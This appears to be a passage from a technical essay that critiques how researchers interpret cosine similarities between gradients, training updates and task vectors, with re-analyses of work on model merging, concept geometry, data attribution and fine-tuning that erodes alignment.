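Larger batches do not fix this, because the irrelevant part of the gradient may be the same in every batch. Split-half reliability would not detect the problem either, since a gradient dominated by text format can have a reliability of 0.99 and still have almost no component along the direction under study.

If a larger network only adds parameters whose movement is irrelevant, the cosine falls as the dimension grows. It did not fall in the simulation by Du and colleagues because their signal had a component along every coordinate, so signal and noise grew together.

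Some evidence suggests that much of the movement in training is unnecessary. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier for 160 epochs, or passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 91.2%. When they froze everything from about epoch 80 except 1,376 parameters in the normalization layers (0.5% of the total), the final accuracy was within one percentage point of that. Training the other 99.5% of the parameters after epoch 80 therefore added almost no accuracy.

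*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) studies a more extreme case, evolution strategies, which train a model by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards those that score better. If the weights wandered at random over a flat loss surface, their squared distance from the start would grow in proportion to the number of steps. For the two language models in the study, the squared distance was within 4% of that prediction. Most of such an update is probably random wandering, so two updates for the same task would have a small cosine even if both contained the same useful change.

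Sparse updates limit the cosine in a similar way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only about 20% of a model's parameters. Such an update can't have a cosine above 0.45 with a vector whose length is spread evenly over all the parameters, even if the two point the same way on the 20% that changed.

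### Networks with different coordinates

Comparing parameters entry by entry assumes that each entry has the same role in both networks. This is usually false for networks trained from different starting points. For example, suppose a hidden layer has two units with incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 4). Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the vector of incoming weights changes from (3, 0, 0, 4) to (0, 4, 3, 0), and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.

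A layer of 4,096 units has more than 10^13,000 possible orderings, all equally likely under random starting weights. Two networks could learn exactly the same units and still have a cosine near zero because the units are in different orders.

The cosine can also be large because of an uninteresting similarity. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, found a cosine of 0.374 between two untrained, randomly initialized copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million parameters. The scale parameters in the normalization layers typically start at 1 in both networks. By the formula for a shared mean, these parameters must account for about 37% of the squared length, although normalization layers usually hold less than 1% of a network's parameters.

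One remedy is to reorder the units of one network to match the other before comparing them. For a single hidden layer, the analyst computes the similarity between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, using either their weights or their outputs on the same inputs. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With several layers, reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so methods that match weights re-match each layer in turn until the pairings stop changing. The final pairings are not guaranteed to be the best ones.

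Matching raises the chance level because it searches for the best match, so the baseline should come from unrelated networks matched in the same way. Some units may also have no counterpart, for instance if one network uses two units to do what the other does with one.

Some symmetries remain after reordering. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the cosine.

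Most of this does not affect gradients computed at the same point, or updates from fine-tuning the same base model, because the units start in the same order and fine-tuning rarely moves them far enough to exchange roles.

### Small cosines over many steps

A small cosine can have a large effect if it recurs over thousands of training steps. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) made the clearest measurements of this, in *No Wrong Turns*. They trained each network twice, with the same starting weights and the same batches. At every step of the second run, they computed the cosine between the batch gradient and the vector from the first run's final weights to the current weights. A positive cosine means that a small enough step against the gradient brings the network closer to those final weights.

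The cosines were tiny and almost always positive. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they were mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02. For ResNet-50 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, they exceeded 0.0018 for most of training, and for a small language model they were a few hundredths. The cosines varied little between random seeds.

Many gradient steps can together cover much of the distance to the final weights even if each has a small cosine with the direction to them. A step of the best length with cosine γ multiplies the remaining distance by √(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.01, one step removes only 0.005% of the distance, but about 14,000 steps halve it. The CIFAR-10 run had about 37,000 steps, enough to reduce the distance to 16% of its initial value. At γ = 0.0018, an angle of 89.9 degrees, the roughly 900,000 steps of the ImageNet run would reduce it to 23%.

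This does not prove that the gradients pointed towards a good solution, because the final weights are where the steps led. Guille-Escuret and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk in very high dimensions, where each step has a cosine of about 1/√n with the direction to the walk's endpoint and n is the number of steps remaining. For a walk as long as the CIFAR-10 run, that is 0.005 at the start, so the measured cosines were 1.5 to 4 times as large. For one as long as the ImageNet run, it is 0.001, or about 0.0017 if the steps shrink as the learning rate did in that run. The threshold of 0.0018 is hardly above 0.0017.

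The stability of the cosines is better evidence than their size. In a random walk with equal steps, the cosine doubles over the first three quarters of the steps, then climbs steeply. The CIFAR-10 cosines showed no such trend for most of training. The ImageNet cosines rose throughout, sharply towards the end, which looks more like the random walk.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also observed that the cosines may grow with the square root of the batch size. The noise formula predicts this for a noisy gradient and a fixed direction, but the random walk predicts it too, because larger batches mean fewer steps in the same number of epochs. Steady cosines do not imply a good solution either, since a simpler network that classified only 59% of images correctly had steadier cosines than the one that reached 90%.

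*The Order Is The Message* (2026), which compares gradients with the direction to a reference solution, argues that a negative cosine need not mean that the network is moving away from the solution, because the best route is rarely a straight line. A plain gradient step with a negative cosine does increase the distance. But optimizers such as Adam combine many past gradients, so the actual step can approach the solution even when the current gradient's cosine is negative.

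### How straight training paths are

Singh and colleagues later compared weights over whole stretches of training. They treated each saved version of ResNet-50 as a vector from the origin, and the cosines between all pairs averaged 0.764. In three Pythia language models, the average rose with model size from 0.68 to 0.82. Part of this similarity comes from the starting weights, which every saved version includes.

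For much of training, ResNet-50's weight movements over successive epochs formed an obtuse angle, so their cosine was negative. Overshooting can explain this. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weights land on the other side of the minimum and the next step takes them back. Consistent with this, the angles became acute just after cuts in the learning rate.

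Wang and colleagues looked for steady drift beneath such noise by fitting a straight line to each weight's value over time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a language model learns from automatically checked answers, the line explained over 70% of the variance for more than 70% of the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, it typically explained about 40%. A line fitted to a random walk with no trend explains about 44% on average, so only the reinforcement learning result suggests real drift.

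Training steps can be nearly orthogonal to each other even when the weights drift steadily in one direction. If every pair of steps has a cosine of 0.0001, the sums of two separate stretches of 10,000 steps each have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Wang and colleagues tested the drift by alternating 20 training steps with 100 steps of straight-line extrapolation. After 180 real training steps, the model matched the mathematics benchmark score that ordinary training reached after 1,100 steps.

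It is unclear how general this is. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that a straight line explained over 98% of the variance in movement along each weight matrix's main direction of change in most cases. The same calculation gives about 96% for a random walk in very high dimensions, so this result is less striking than it looks. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) ran a harder test, using a linear fit to the first ten saved versions of a model to predict the next five. The fit predicted more than half of the parameter updates poorly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found that the distance covered by reinforcement learning levelled off within about 50 steps, which would not happen under steady drift.

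## Observation: near-right angles between task vectors

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model by adding their task vectors to it, which takes much less compute than training one model on all the tasks. Related directions can have small cosines, so near-zero cosines between task vectors are not enough to show that the tasks are separate and will merge without interfering, although researchers often interpret them that way.

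The idea comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. The task vectors were typically close to orthogonal. The largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as two that use satellite images, so the cosine reflected some of the similarity between tasks. Adding two task vectors to the base model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2%, while training one model on all eight tasks gave 99.4%.

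Ilharco and colleagues only speculated that the near-right angles kept interference low. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues later wrote in *No Task Left Behind* (2025) that people see orthogonality as fundamental to merging. But *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) points out that the original experiments covered only almost orthogonal tasks. Those experiments could not show whether less orthogonal tasks would have merged any worse.

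### Why orthogonal updates can still interfere

Suppose task A has the loss (x − 1)² + 100y² and the base model is at (0, 0), where this loss is 1. Fine-tuning on A moves the model to (1, 0), so A's task vector is (1, 0). If B's task vector is (0, 1), the two are exactly orthogonal. But adding both to the base model moves it to (1, 1), where the loss on A is 100. Fine-tuning on A didn't change y because y already had the best value for A, even though the loss on A is very sensitive to y.

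The same can happen in a real network. A fine-tuned model is usually near a minimum of its own loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the damage from adding another task vector depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves along that vector. The cosine between the task vectors does not measure this curvature.

*Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how much merging raises the loss on any task, based on both curvature and angle. The proof assumes that the merging weights are non-negative and add up to 1, that each task vector has a squared length of at most C, and that the curvature near each fine-tuned model is at most L. If no cosine exceeds ε in absolute value, the loss rises by at most LC(1 + ε). Going from orthogonal to parallel task vectors therefore only doubles the bound, whereas L and C can vary by orders of magnitude.

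Even that doubling comes from negative cosines. If two task vectors each have squared length C and the cosine between them is c, averaging them equally gives a merged model at squared distance C(1 − c)/2 from each fine-tuned model. A positive cosine brings the merged model closer to both, and two identical task vectors average to the same vector with no loss.

### A floor and a ceiling

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) gives two reference points for judging how small a cosine "close to zero" is. McClendon trained two specialists from the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. One specialist learned from tasks of difficulty 1 and the other from tasks of difficulty 2. Both used LoRA with rank 16 on the same 252 weight matrices.

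The two task vectors had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, an angle of 84 to 87 degrees. McClendon set a floor using pairs of random rank-16 adapters with the same shapes, whose cosines were below 0.0001 in absolute value. Two checkpoints of the same training run provided a ceiling, with cosines of 0.78 to 0.81. The task vectors' cosine was therefore hundreds of times the floor and about an eighth of the ceiling.

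McClendon also matched the random adapters' singular values to those of the trained ones. The standard deviation of the cosine was then about 0.00002, close to the isotropic value of 1/√d. Low rank makes no difference here because the random adapters can still point in any direction. A cosine of 0.06 is 3,000 of these standard deviations from zero, but McClendon chose not to report such distances, calling them inflated and uninformative. This was a good decision, because even the cosine after the first training iteration, only 0.002, is 100 standard deviations from zero.

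The floor shows that the low-rank format alone does not produce a cosine of 0.06, but a shared skill is not the only remaining explanation. The specialists also had the same apps, interface and training recipe, any of which could push their weights in a common direction. An adapter trained with the same recipe on an unrelated task would be a more informative floor.

A larger problem with the ceiling is that the two checkpoints' task vectors both include the earlier training, like the cumulative task vectors in *ACLArena*, so they would be similar even if the training had no consistent direction. In a high-dimensional random walk with equal steps, the positions after s and t steps have a cosine of √(s/t), where s < t. For iterations 5 and 8, this would be 0.79, so the measured ceiling of 0.78 to 0.81 is compatible with steps in unrelated directions.

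Training the same specialist twice with different seeds would give a baseline for the cosine of 0.10 between different specialists. If the two runs had a cosine of 0.12, different specialists would be nearly as similar as two runs of one specialist. If the two runs had a cosine of 0.8, the specialists would be clearly different. McClendon trained each model with only one seed, so either is possible. In the earlier CLIP experiments, Ilharco and colleagues came closer to measuring this baseline. They trained five models with different seeds on each of two tasks, but used them to compare the accuracy of the 25 possible merged pairs, which varied little.

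The merged specialists did about as well as a model trained on both sets of tasks. They completed 14.3% or 15.5% of 168 test tasks, depending on the merging method, compared with 16.1% for the jointly trained model and 12.5% and 13.7% for the two specialists before merging. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were about ten percentage points wide, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance from merging.

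The merged models did score lower on a finer measure, the average share of each task's checks that a model passed. They scored 0.45 and 0.46, compared with 0.54 for the jointly trained model and 0.52 for the difficulty-2 specialist. McClendon warns against reading much into this difference, since the merged models beat that specialist on completed tasks. But a loss of this kind would not be surprising, because averaging two orthogonal updates halves the length of each, however little they interfere.

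### Signs and supports

McClendon reports two further measures, sign agreement and support overlap. The specialists changed a parameter in the same direction 51.9% of the time, which McClendon describes as chance. However, this number is almost exactly what the cosine predicts. If the entries of two vectors are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability

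1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.06, the expected sign agreement is 51.9%. Sign agreement therefore expresses the same weak similarity on a different scale and isn't separate evidence that the specialists are unrelated. With a million independent entries, chance agreement would almost always fall within about 0.15 percentage points of 50%.

McClendon also describes the sign agreement as flat during training, while the cosine rose from 0.002 to 0.103. The formula predicts that sign agreement would rise from 50.1% to 53.3%, which would be easy to miss on a graph. The prediction is approximate because real weight changes aren't exactly normally distributed and McClendon counted only entries above a size threshold in both vectors.

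The support of a task vector is the set of parameters that it changes by more than some threshold. McClendon presents the two specialists' task vectors as nearly perpendicular despite a support overlap of about 65%. A large overlap is compatible with a near-right angle because the support ignores signs. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have identical supports and a cosine of 0.

Support overlap also has a chance level. If each specialist changes a random 65% of the parameters by more than the threshold, 65% of one specialist's support will also be in the other's. Lowering the threshold raises the overlap. With LoRA, the overlap would approach 100%, because the product of two dense thin matrices changes practically every entry. An overlap of 65% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of each support.

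These measures help explain why the choice of merging method made so little difference. TIES resolves sign disagreements, and RAM+ treats parameters differently depending on whether one or both specialists changed them. When signs agree only slightly more than half the time and the supports mostly reflect the LoRA format, neither method has much useful information to work with.

### Does the cosine predict merging quality?

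The most direct evidence that the angle matters comes from Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*. They trained a single vector δ and subtracted it from all eight task vectors of a CLIP model. They chose δ to reduce the cosines between the task vectors while keeping δ itself short, so that each separate model would still work. In a second experiment, they reversed the objective to increase the cosines. The average accuracies for a smaller and a larger CLIP model were:

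| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Separate models, original | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Merged, original | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Merged, cosines reduced | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Separate models, cosines increased | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| Merged, cosines increased | 31.8% | 55.5% |

Increasing the cosines barely affected the separate models but made the merged models worse than the base model. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because Xiong and colleagues deliberately changed the angles.

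Their theory doesn't explain the result, though. They approximate the extra loss on task i from adding the other task vectors as

Gᵢ ≈ kᵢ Σ λⱼ (τᵢ · τⱼ)

Here τ is a task vector, λ is its merging weight and the sum runs over the other tasks. The constant kᵢ is negative because a task vector points roughly against the gradient. Orthogonal task vectors make Gᵢ zero, which is why Xiong and colleagues aim for them. But positive cosines make Gᵢ negative, so the other task vectors should reduce the loss on task i. The collapse must therefore come from the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out.

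Overshooting is a likely cause. Xiong and colleagues chose the merging weight from values between 0.3 and 1. Even at 0.3, merging adds any component shared by all eight task vectors 2.4 times. If the loss is quadratic and its minimum is one task vector from the base model, moving 2.4 times that far gives about twice the base model's loss.

The same multiplication applies to δ. Each separate model contains one copy of it, but the merged model contains at least 2.4 copies, so the good accuracy of the separate models doesn't show that this larger amount is harmless. Adding 2.4 copies of δ to each separate model would test this. If the separate models also collapsed, the cause would be the size of the shared component rather than the angle between the tasks.

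Small cosines matter more when there are more tasks. The sum of T task vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine c has squared length T + T(T − 1)c. Compared with orthogonal vectors, a cosine of 0.14 makes the squared length 14% larger for two tasks but almost doubles it for eight. McClendon's cosine of 0.10 between two specialists is therefore much less concerning than the same cosine would be among eight.

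Other work enforces orthogonality during fine-tuning. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that tasks using separate internal features do not interfere, under a linear approximation of the network. They also derive orthogonal weights from the same assumption, so they call orthogonality a clue rather than a direct cause. Its value as a clue depends on how often it occurs without separate features.

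Near-right angles between vectors are very common in high dimensions. Angles between random columns with 768 entries, for example, are close to 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees. Liu and colleagues report that the angles between columns of CLIP's weight matrices peak sharply at 90 degrees and suggest that pretraining pushes them there, but an untrained network would show a similar peak.

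One training method penalizes each weight update unless its columns are orthogonal and have length 1. For the larger CLIP model, the method raised the merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. The penalty controls the size of the updates as well as their angles, so the gain could come from either.

Liu and colleagues also report that the merged model's accuracy relative to the separate models rose from 89% to 100%, which they interpret as almost no interference. Dividing the merged model's absolute accuracies by these percentages suggests that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%. Much of the relative improvement therefore comes from this drop.

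Marczak and colleagues found no clear correlation between merging quality and the cosine between each task vector and the sum of all the task vectors. Xiong and colleagues measured a different cosine, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The sum includes the task vector itself, so for eight orthogonal vectors of equal length, every such cosine is 1/√8, or about 0.35, whatever the accuracies are. Cosines that hardly vary can't predict much, so this result is only weak evidence about the angles between pairs of tasks.

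If the data are available, researchers can measure interference without using angles. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) compares the output probabilities of the merged model with those of each fine-tuned model on that model's own task, and chooses the merging weights that minimise the differences. A difference of zero means that merging has left the model's behaviour on that task unchanged, which near-orthogonal task vectors do not guarantee.

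### Small cosines inside a shared subspace

Marczak and colleagues propose comparing subspaces instead. For each layer, they find the main output directions of the merged weight update, using enough of them to reproduce the update to within 5%. They measure how much of each task's update lies in the subspace spanned by these directions. This alignment correlated with the improvement from merging at 0.88. If each of the eight tasks counts as one independent point, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.98, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

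The alignments ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but these absolute values are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, even an unrelated matrix with m rows would have an alignment of about √(k/m) with a subspace of k dimensions, or 0.71 if k is half of m. k can be large because reproducing an update to within 5% can take many directions. Second, the merged update contains each task's own update, which raises the alignment further. Neither problem removes the correlation, since k is the same for every task in a layer.

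Two weight updates can have the same column space and still be orthogonal. Suppose two large matrices are zero except in their top-left corners, where one has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is zero, but the columns of each matrix span the same plane. A near-zero cosine therefore does not rule out that two tasks use the same few directions in different ways.

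Marczak and colleagues also replaced the singular values of the merged update, which measure its strength along each direction, with their average. This weakens the few directions that many tasks share and strengthens the others. For one CLIP model, accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 75.4% to 90.6%. The result fits the overshooting explanation for the collapse that Xiong and colleagues observed, since both methods change how strongly a shared component enters the merged model. The two papers may therefore disagree more about which cosine to measure than about merging.

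Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces in each layer, largely regardless of task, data or starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and 500 image models.

A shared subspace would be compatible with near-orthogonal task vectors. In its simplest form, the method for finding such a subspace stacks the corresponding weight matrices from all the models and finds the main directions of their columns. Suppose the columns of every 4,096-by-4,096 update lie in the same 16 dimensions. Each column then has only 16 free coefficients, but the whole matrix has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536. If two models' coefficients are independent, the cosine between their updates has a standard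 deviation of only about 0.004.

The shared subspaces are more or less surprising depending on the baseline. Kaushik and colleagues use a baseline in which each model learns independent directions. Models fine-tuned from the same base would depart from this baseline even if their training had nothing in common. The method subtracts an average for each feature before looking for shared directions, but it does not subtract the average weight matrix. In a collection of full models with a common base, most of the base model's weights therefore remain in every matrix, and the main directions found could simply be those of the base.

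The LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the updates. For the other fine-tuned models, subtracting the base weights first would show how much of the shared subspace comes from fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch also avoid it and are a better test of the claim that starting weights don't matter. Kaushik and colleagues also present a theory of when one can reliably estimate a shared subspace, but they state that it does not prove that such subspaces are universal.

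### Right angles in an output embedding

A similar dispute arose in interpretability over directions that represent concepts. A language model's output embedding contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with the model's internal state. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) used these vectors to study how models represent hierarchies, such as birds being a kind of animal.

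Park and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect right angles. Suppose adding a direction for "animal" to the internal state makes all animal words more likely without changing the odds of a bird relative to a mammal. The change in those odds depends on the inner product between the "animal" direction and the difference between bird and mammal vectors, so this inner product must be zero. By a similar argument, the "animal" direction should be orthogonal to the difference between the "bird" and "animal" directions. They tested this on hundreds of concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found angles close to the predicted 90 degrees.

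In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with groups of words that should not have this structure. One set contained emotions such as joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposed rather than orthogonal, and another contained random words in meaningless categories. Both sets produced the same right angles, so Golechha and colleagues concluded that the orthogonality was trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

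A simple calculation shows how a meaningless grouping of words can pass the test. If p is the average vector of a large group of words and c is the average vector of a random subset, then the average of c over all subsets of that size is p. The expected inner product of p with c − p is therefore zero for any set of vectors, and in high dimensions a single subset will usually give a cosine close to zero. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, so the calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't reproduce their method.

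The right angle provides some information, because it depends on the smaller group being part of the larger one. If the two groups consist of unrelated random vectors with mean zero, and the larger has ten times as many words, the expected cosine between p and c − p is about −0.3. The test can therefore distinguish a subset from an unrelated group, but it can't distinguish a meaningful subset, such as birds among animals, from an arbitrary subset of a meaningless category.

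Park and colleagues also had evidence that did not rely on right angles. They estimated each concept's direction from some of its words and found that the concept's remaining words generally had large components along it, while random words did not. A meaningless category would fail this test because its remaining words would have no more in common with the words used for the estimate than random words do.

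## Re-analysis: restricting the comparison to chosen coordinates

When a cosine over a whole model is near zero, a researcher can recompute it on a smaller set of parameters where a relationship seems more likely. The new value is often larger, but so are the values that unrelated directions would produce. Bach and colleagues did this after finding a whole-model cosine of 0.006, and their paper gives enough numbers to check how much the restriction helped.

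They hypothesised that fine-tuning on examples with long gradients pulls a model back towards its pretrained weights. They defined the reversion direction r as the pretrained weights minus the aligned weights, and computed the loss gradient g for each of 500 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions with answers. They compared the 20% of examples with the longest gradients to the middle 20%.

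Bach and colleagues attributed the 0.006 to concentration of measure, although high dimension alone does not make related vectors nearly orthogonal. Their remedy, which they call TopK-Cosine, takes one part of the model, such as a single weight matrix, and computes the cosine between g and r on only the k entries where r is largest in absolute value. They used k = 1,000 throughout.

### Splitting a cosine in two

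Let S be the selected entries and U the rest. Let p_g be the share of g's squared length that lies in S, and p_r the same share for r. Then

cos(g, r) = √(p_g · p_r) × cos_S + √((1 − p_g)(1 − p_r)) × cos_U

where cos_S and cos_U are the cosines computed on each set of entries. A high cosine on a few entries may therefore contribute almost nothing to the full cosine. In the extreme case, keeping a single entry gives a cosine of 1 or −1 for any two vectors that are not zero there.

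Under the isotropic null, reducing the comparison from n entries to k raises the standard deviation of chance cosines from 1/√n to 1/√k. The restricted cosine is stronger evidence than the full one only if it is more than √(n/k) times as large.

Bach and colleagues report both versions for one matrix, the V projection in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This matrix determines what information the layer's attention heads pass on. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the model's width as 1,536, with two key-value heads of size 128, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also gives two key-value heads. The matrix therefore has 1,536 × (2 × 128) = 393,216 entries.

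| | Whole matrix | Top 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, longest gradients | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| Mean cosine, middle group | 0.027 | 0.104 |
| Standard deviation of chance cosines | 0.0016 | 0.032 |
| Distance of the first row from zero, in standard deviations | 18 | 3.8 |
| Correlation of cosine with gradient length | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The cosine grew about fourfold, while the chance spread grew about twentyfold. The restricted cosine would need to be 0.58 to be as far from chance as before. The distances in the table are for a typical single example. Averaging over many independent gradients would increase both distances by the same factor, so the whole-matrix cosine would still be farther from chance.

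A simple model can produce such a rise without giving the selected entries any special role. Suppose every entry of g is a small constant times the matching entry of r, plus noise of the same size everywhere. The noise makes up nearly all of g, so p_g is about k/n, and the cosine on the selected entries is √(p_r/p_g) times the full cosine. If the entries of r are normally distributed, the largest 1,000 account for about 2.8% of its squared length, and the cosine rises from 0.029 to about 0.096. If the tails are slightly heavier and these entries account for 4.3%, the cosine rises to 0.119.

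In that last case, the selected entries contribute only 0.001 to the full cosine of 0.029, and the other 392,216 entries contribute 0.028. TopK-Cosine would then discard about 96% of the agreement between the gradient and the reversion direction. Bach and colleagues do not report these two contributions, so the true split could differ, but the larger cosine is not evidence that the agreement is concentrated in the selected entries.

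Both distances from chance are probably overstated. The 1,000 entries may lie in a few rows or columns of the matrix, where gradient entries tend to be correlated. If this correlation reduced their effective dimension to 100, the chance spread would be 0.1 and a cosine of 0.119 would be unremarkable. The whole-matrix cosine of 0.029 would also be unremarkable if the matrix had an effective dimension of about 1,200.

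Bach and colleagues say that the two measures capture the same effect and that the larger values are easier to interpret. They do not argue that the restriction strengthened their evidence. The relative gap between the groups grew from about 7% to 14%, but the cosines must also have become more variable within the groups, since the correlation with gradient length did not improve.

The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced these numbers. Another table gives the same TopK-Cosine values and correlation for Qwen2.5-7B, but the method description names the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If they came from the larger model, whose V projection has 1,835,008 entries, the distance from chance would have fallen from 39 standard deviations to 3.8.

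### What the p-values test

Bach and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for Qwen's V projection, but these come from testing whether the cosine increases with gradient length, not whether it differs from chance. In the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the longest gradients had a mean TopK-Cosine of 0.104 in the MLP weights, which process each position separately, and −0.098 in the attention output matrix. Both means are about three standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null. Bach and colleagues count only the MLP result as directional alignment, because the cosine in the attention output matrix did not correlate significantly with gradient length.

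The reported correlations and p-values match a sample of about 200 examples rather than 500. Since the two groups together contain 40% of the 500, the correlations probably cover only those groups. Leaving out the examples in between tends to inflate a correlation, and without the shortest gradients, we can't tell whether the trend continues among them.

Answer length could explain much of the correlation. In a separate audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues found that answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the long-gradient group and 54.6 in the moderate group. When the loss is averaged over only a few tokens, their gradients have less chance to cancel, so short answers tend to have longer gradients. These gradients may also point in a different direction, because much of each one comes from the opening words, where a chat model would usually begin a longer answer. Comparing examples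 with equally long answers would help separate the effects of gradient length and answer length.

Format also matters for the reversion direction. The difference between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version includes everything the model learned in between, such as how to lay out an answer and when to stop. The entries that changed most, which Bach and colleagues describe as critical to alignment, are therefore not necessarily critical to safety.

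They report 12 combinations of model and component, ten of them in the last layer. All five last-layer results for Qwen remain significant after correcting for 12 tests, which lowers the p threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. For LLaMA, the V projection is also significant after correction, but the MLP weights, with a correlation of 0.18, probably are not. The V projection shows the clearest trend in LLaMA, but its cosines are negative in both groups (−0.029 and −0.033), the opposite sign from the V projection in Qwen.

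Bach and colleagues also conclude that the effect is confined to the last layer, because they found none in the middle third of either model. But restricting the comparison to 1,000 entries discards much more of the update there. The middle third of Qwen2.5-1.5B has roughly 400 million weights, and if their changes are normally distributed, the 1,000 largest account for about 0.006% of the squared length. Under the simple model above, a cosine 100 standard deviations from zero over all the weights would be less than one standard deviation from zero over those 1,000. Keeping the same proportion of entries in each component would make the comparison fairer.

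### The sign of the effect

A plain training step goes against g, so a positive cosine between g and r means that the step moves the weights away from the pretrained model. By the paper's definitions, Qwen's positive cosines contradict the hypothesis, and the negative ones in LLaMA's attention matrices fit it. The code may use the opposite sign, for instance by storing the direction of descent as g, which would reverse both conclusions. The sign therefore needs to be checked before anyone relies on the analysis.

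Bach and colleagues call the direction analysis preliminary, and the rest of their paper does not depend on it. Their method filters examples by gradient length alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on examples of moderate gradient length resulted in an average attack success rate of 10.2%, compared with 31.1% for a random selection and 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The models' outputs also give more direct evidence of reversion, using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Qwen's divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on long-gradient examples and 0.18 after training on moderate ones. Its divergence from the aligned model was 0.25 and 0.17, respectively. LLaMA showed the same pattern. A model's outputs can become more like those of the pretrained model without its weights moving back along r, so the hypothesis could be right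 about behaviour even if the weights move the other way.

### Single layers in data attribution

Data attribution traces a model's predictions to individual training examples. It is useful for testing restrictions because researchers can remove the examples it identifies, retrain the model and see what changes. Many implementations compare gradients only in the last layer to save computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on a small classifier of news articles in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*.

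The average cosine between the gradients of different examples was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. By the formula for a shared mean, up to about a quarter of the squared length of a late-layer gradient may be common to all examples, and this part can't help distinguish the examples.

Yeh and colleagues then removed the training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained. When they chose the examples by first-layer gradients, the model's score for the correct class fell by 0.077 on average. With last-layer gradients it fell by 0.016, and with third-layer gradients it rose by 0.012. The layers with the largest cosines gave the worst attributions, which is a good reason not to choose coordinates because they produce large cosines.

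A very small set of parameters can also dominate a comparison. Of the classifier's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, 102 were biases, which are constants that a network adds to its units' inputs. Summed over training, the biases' gradients were longer than those of all the other weights, even though the biases moved much less. Leaving the biases out of the comparison increased the average fall in the score from 0.036 to 0.065.

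Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to cancellation, in which examples have large but opposing gradients that leave the weights almost unchanged. They recommend using the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model. In a BERT model trained to detect toxic comments, removing the examples chosen using the word embeddings lowered the score by 0.100, compared with 0.013 for examples chosen using the last layer.

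*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that this advice does not generalize. Vitel and Chhabra corrupted some training labels in eight language tasks, used gradients from different layers to find the least helpful 30% of examples, and retrained four models without them. Cancellation had little or no correlation with the resulting accuracy. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best in Mistral 7B, and middle layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3.2 1B, no layer beat removing examples at random.

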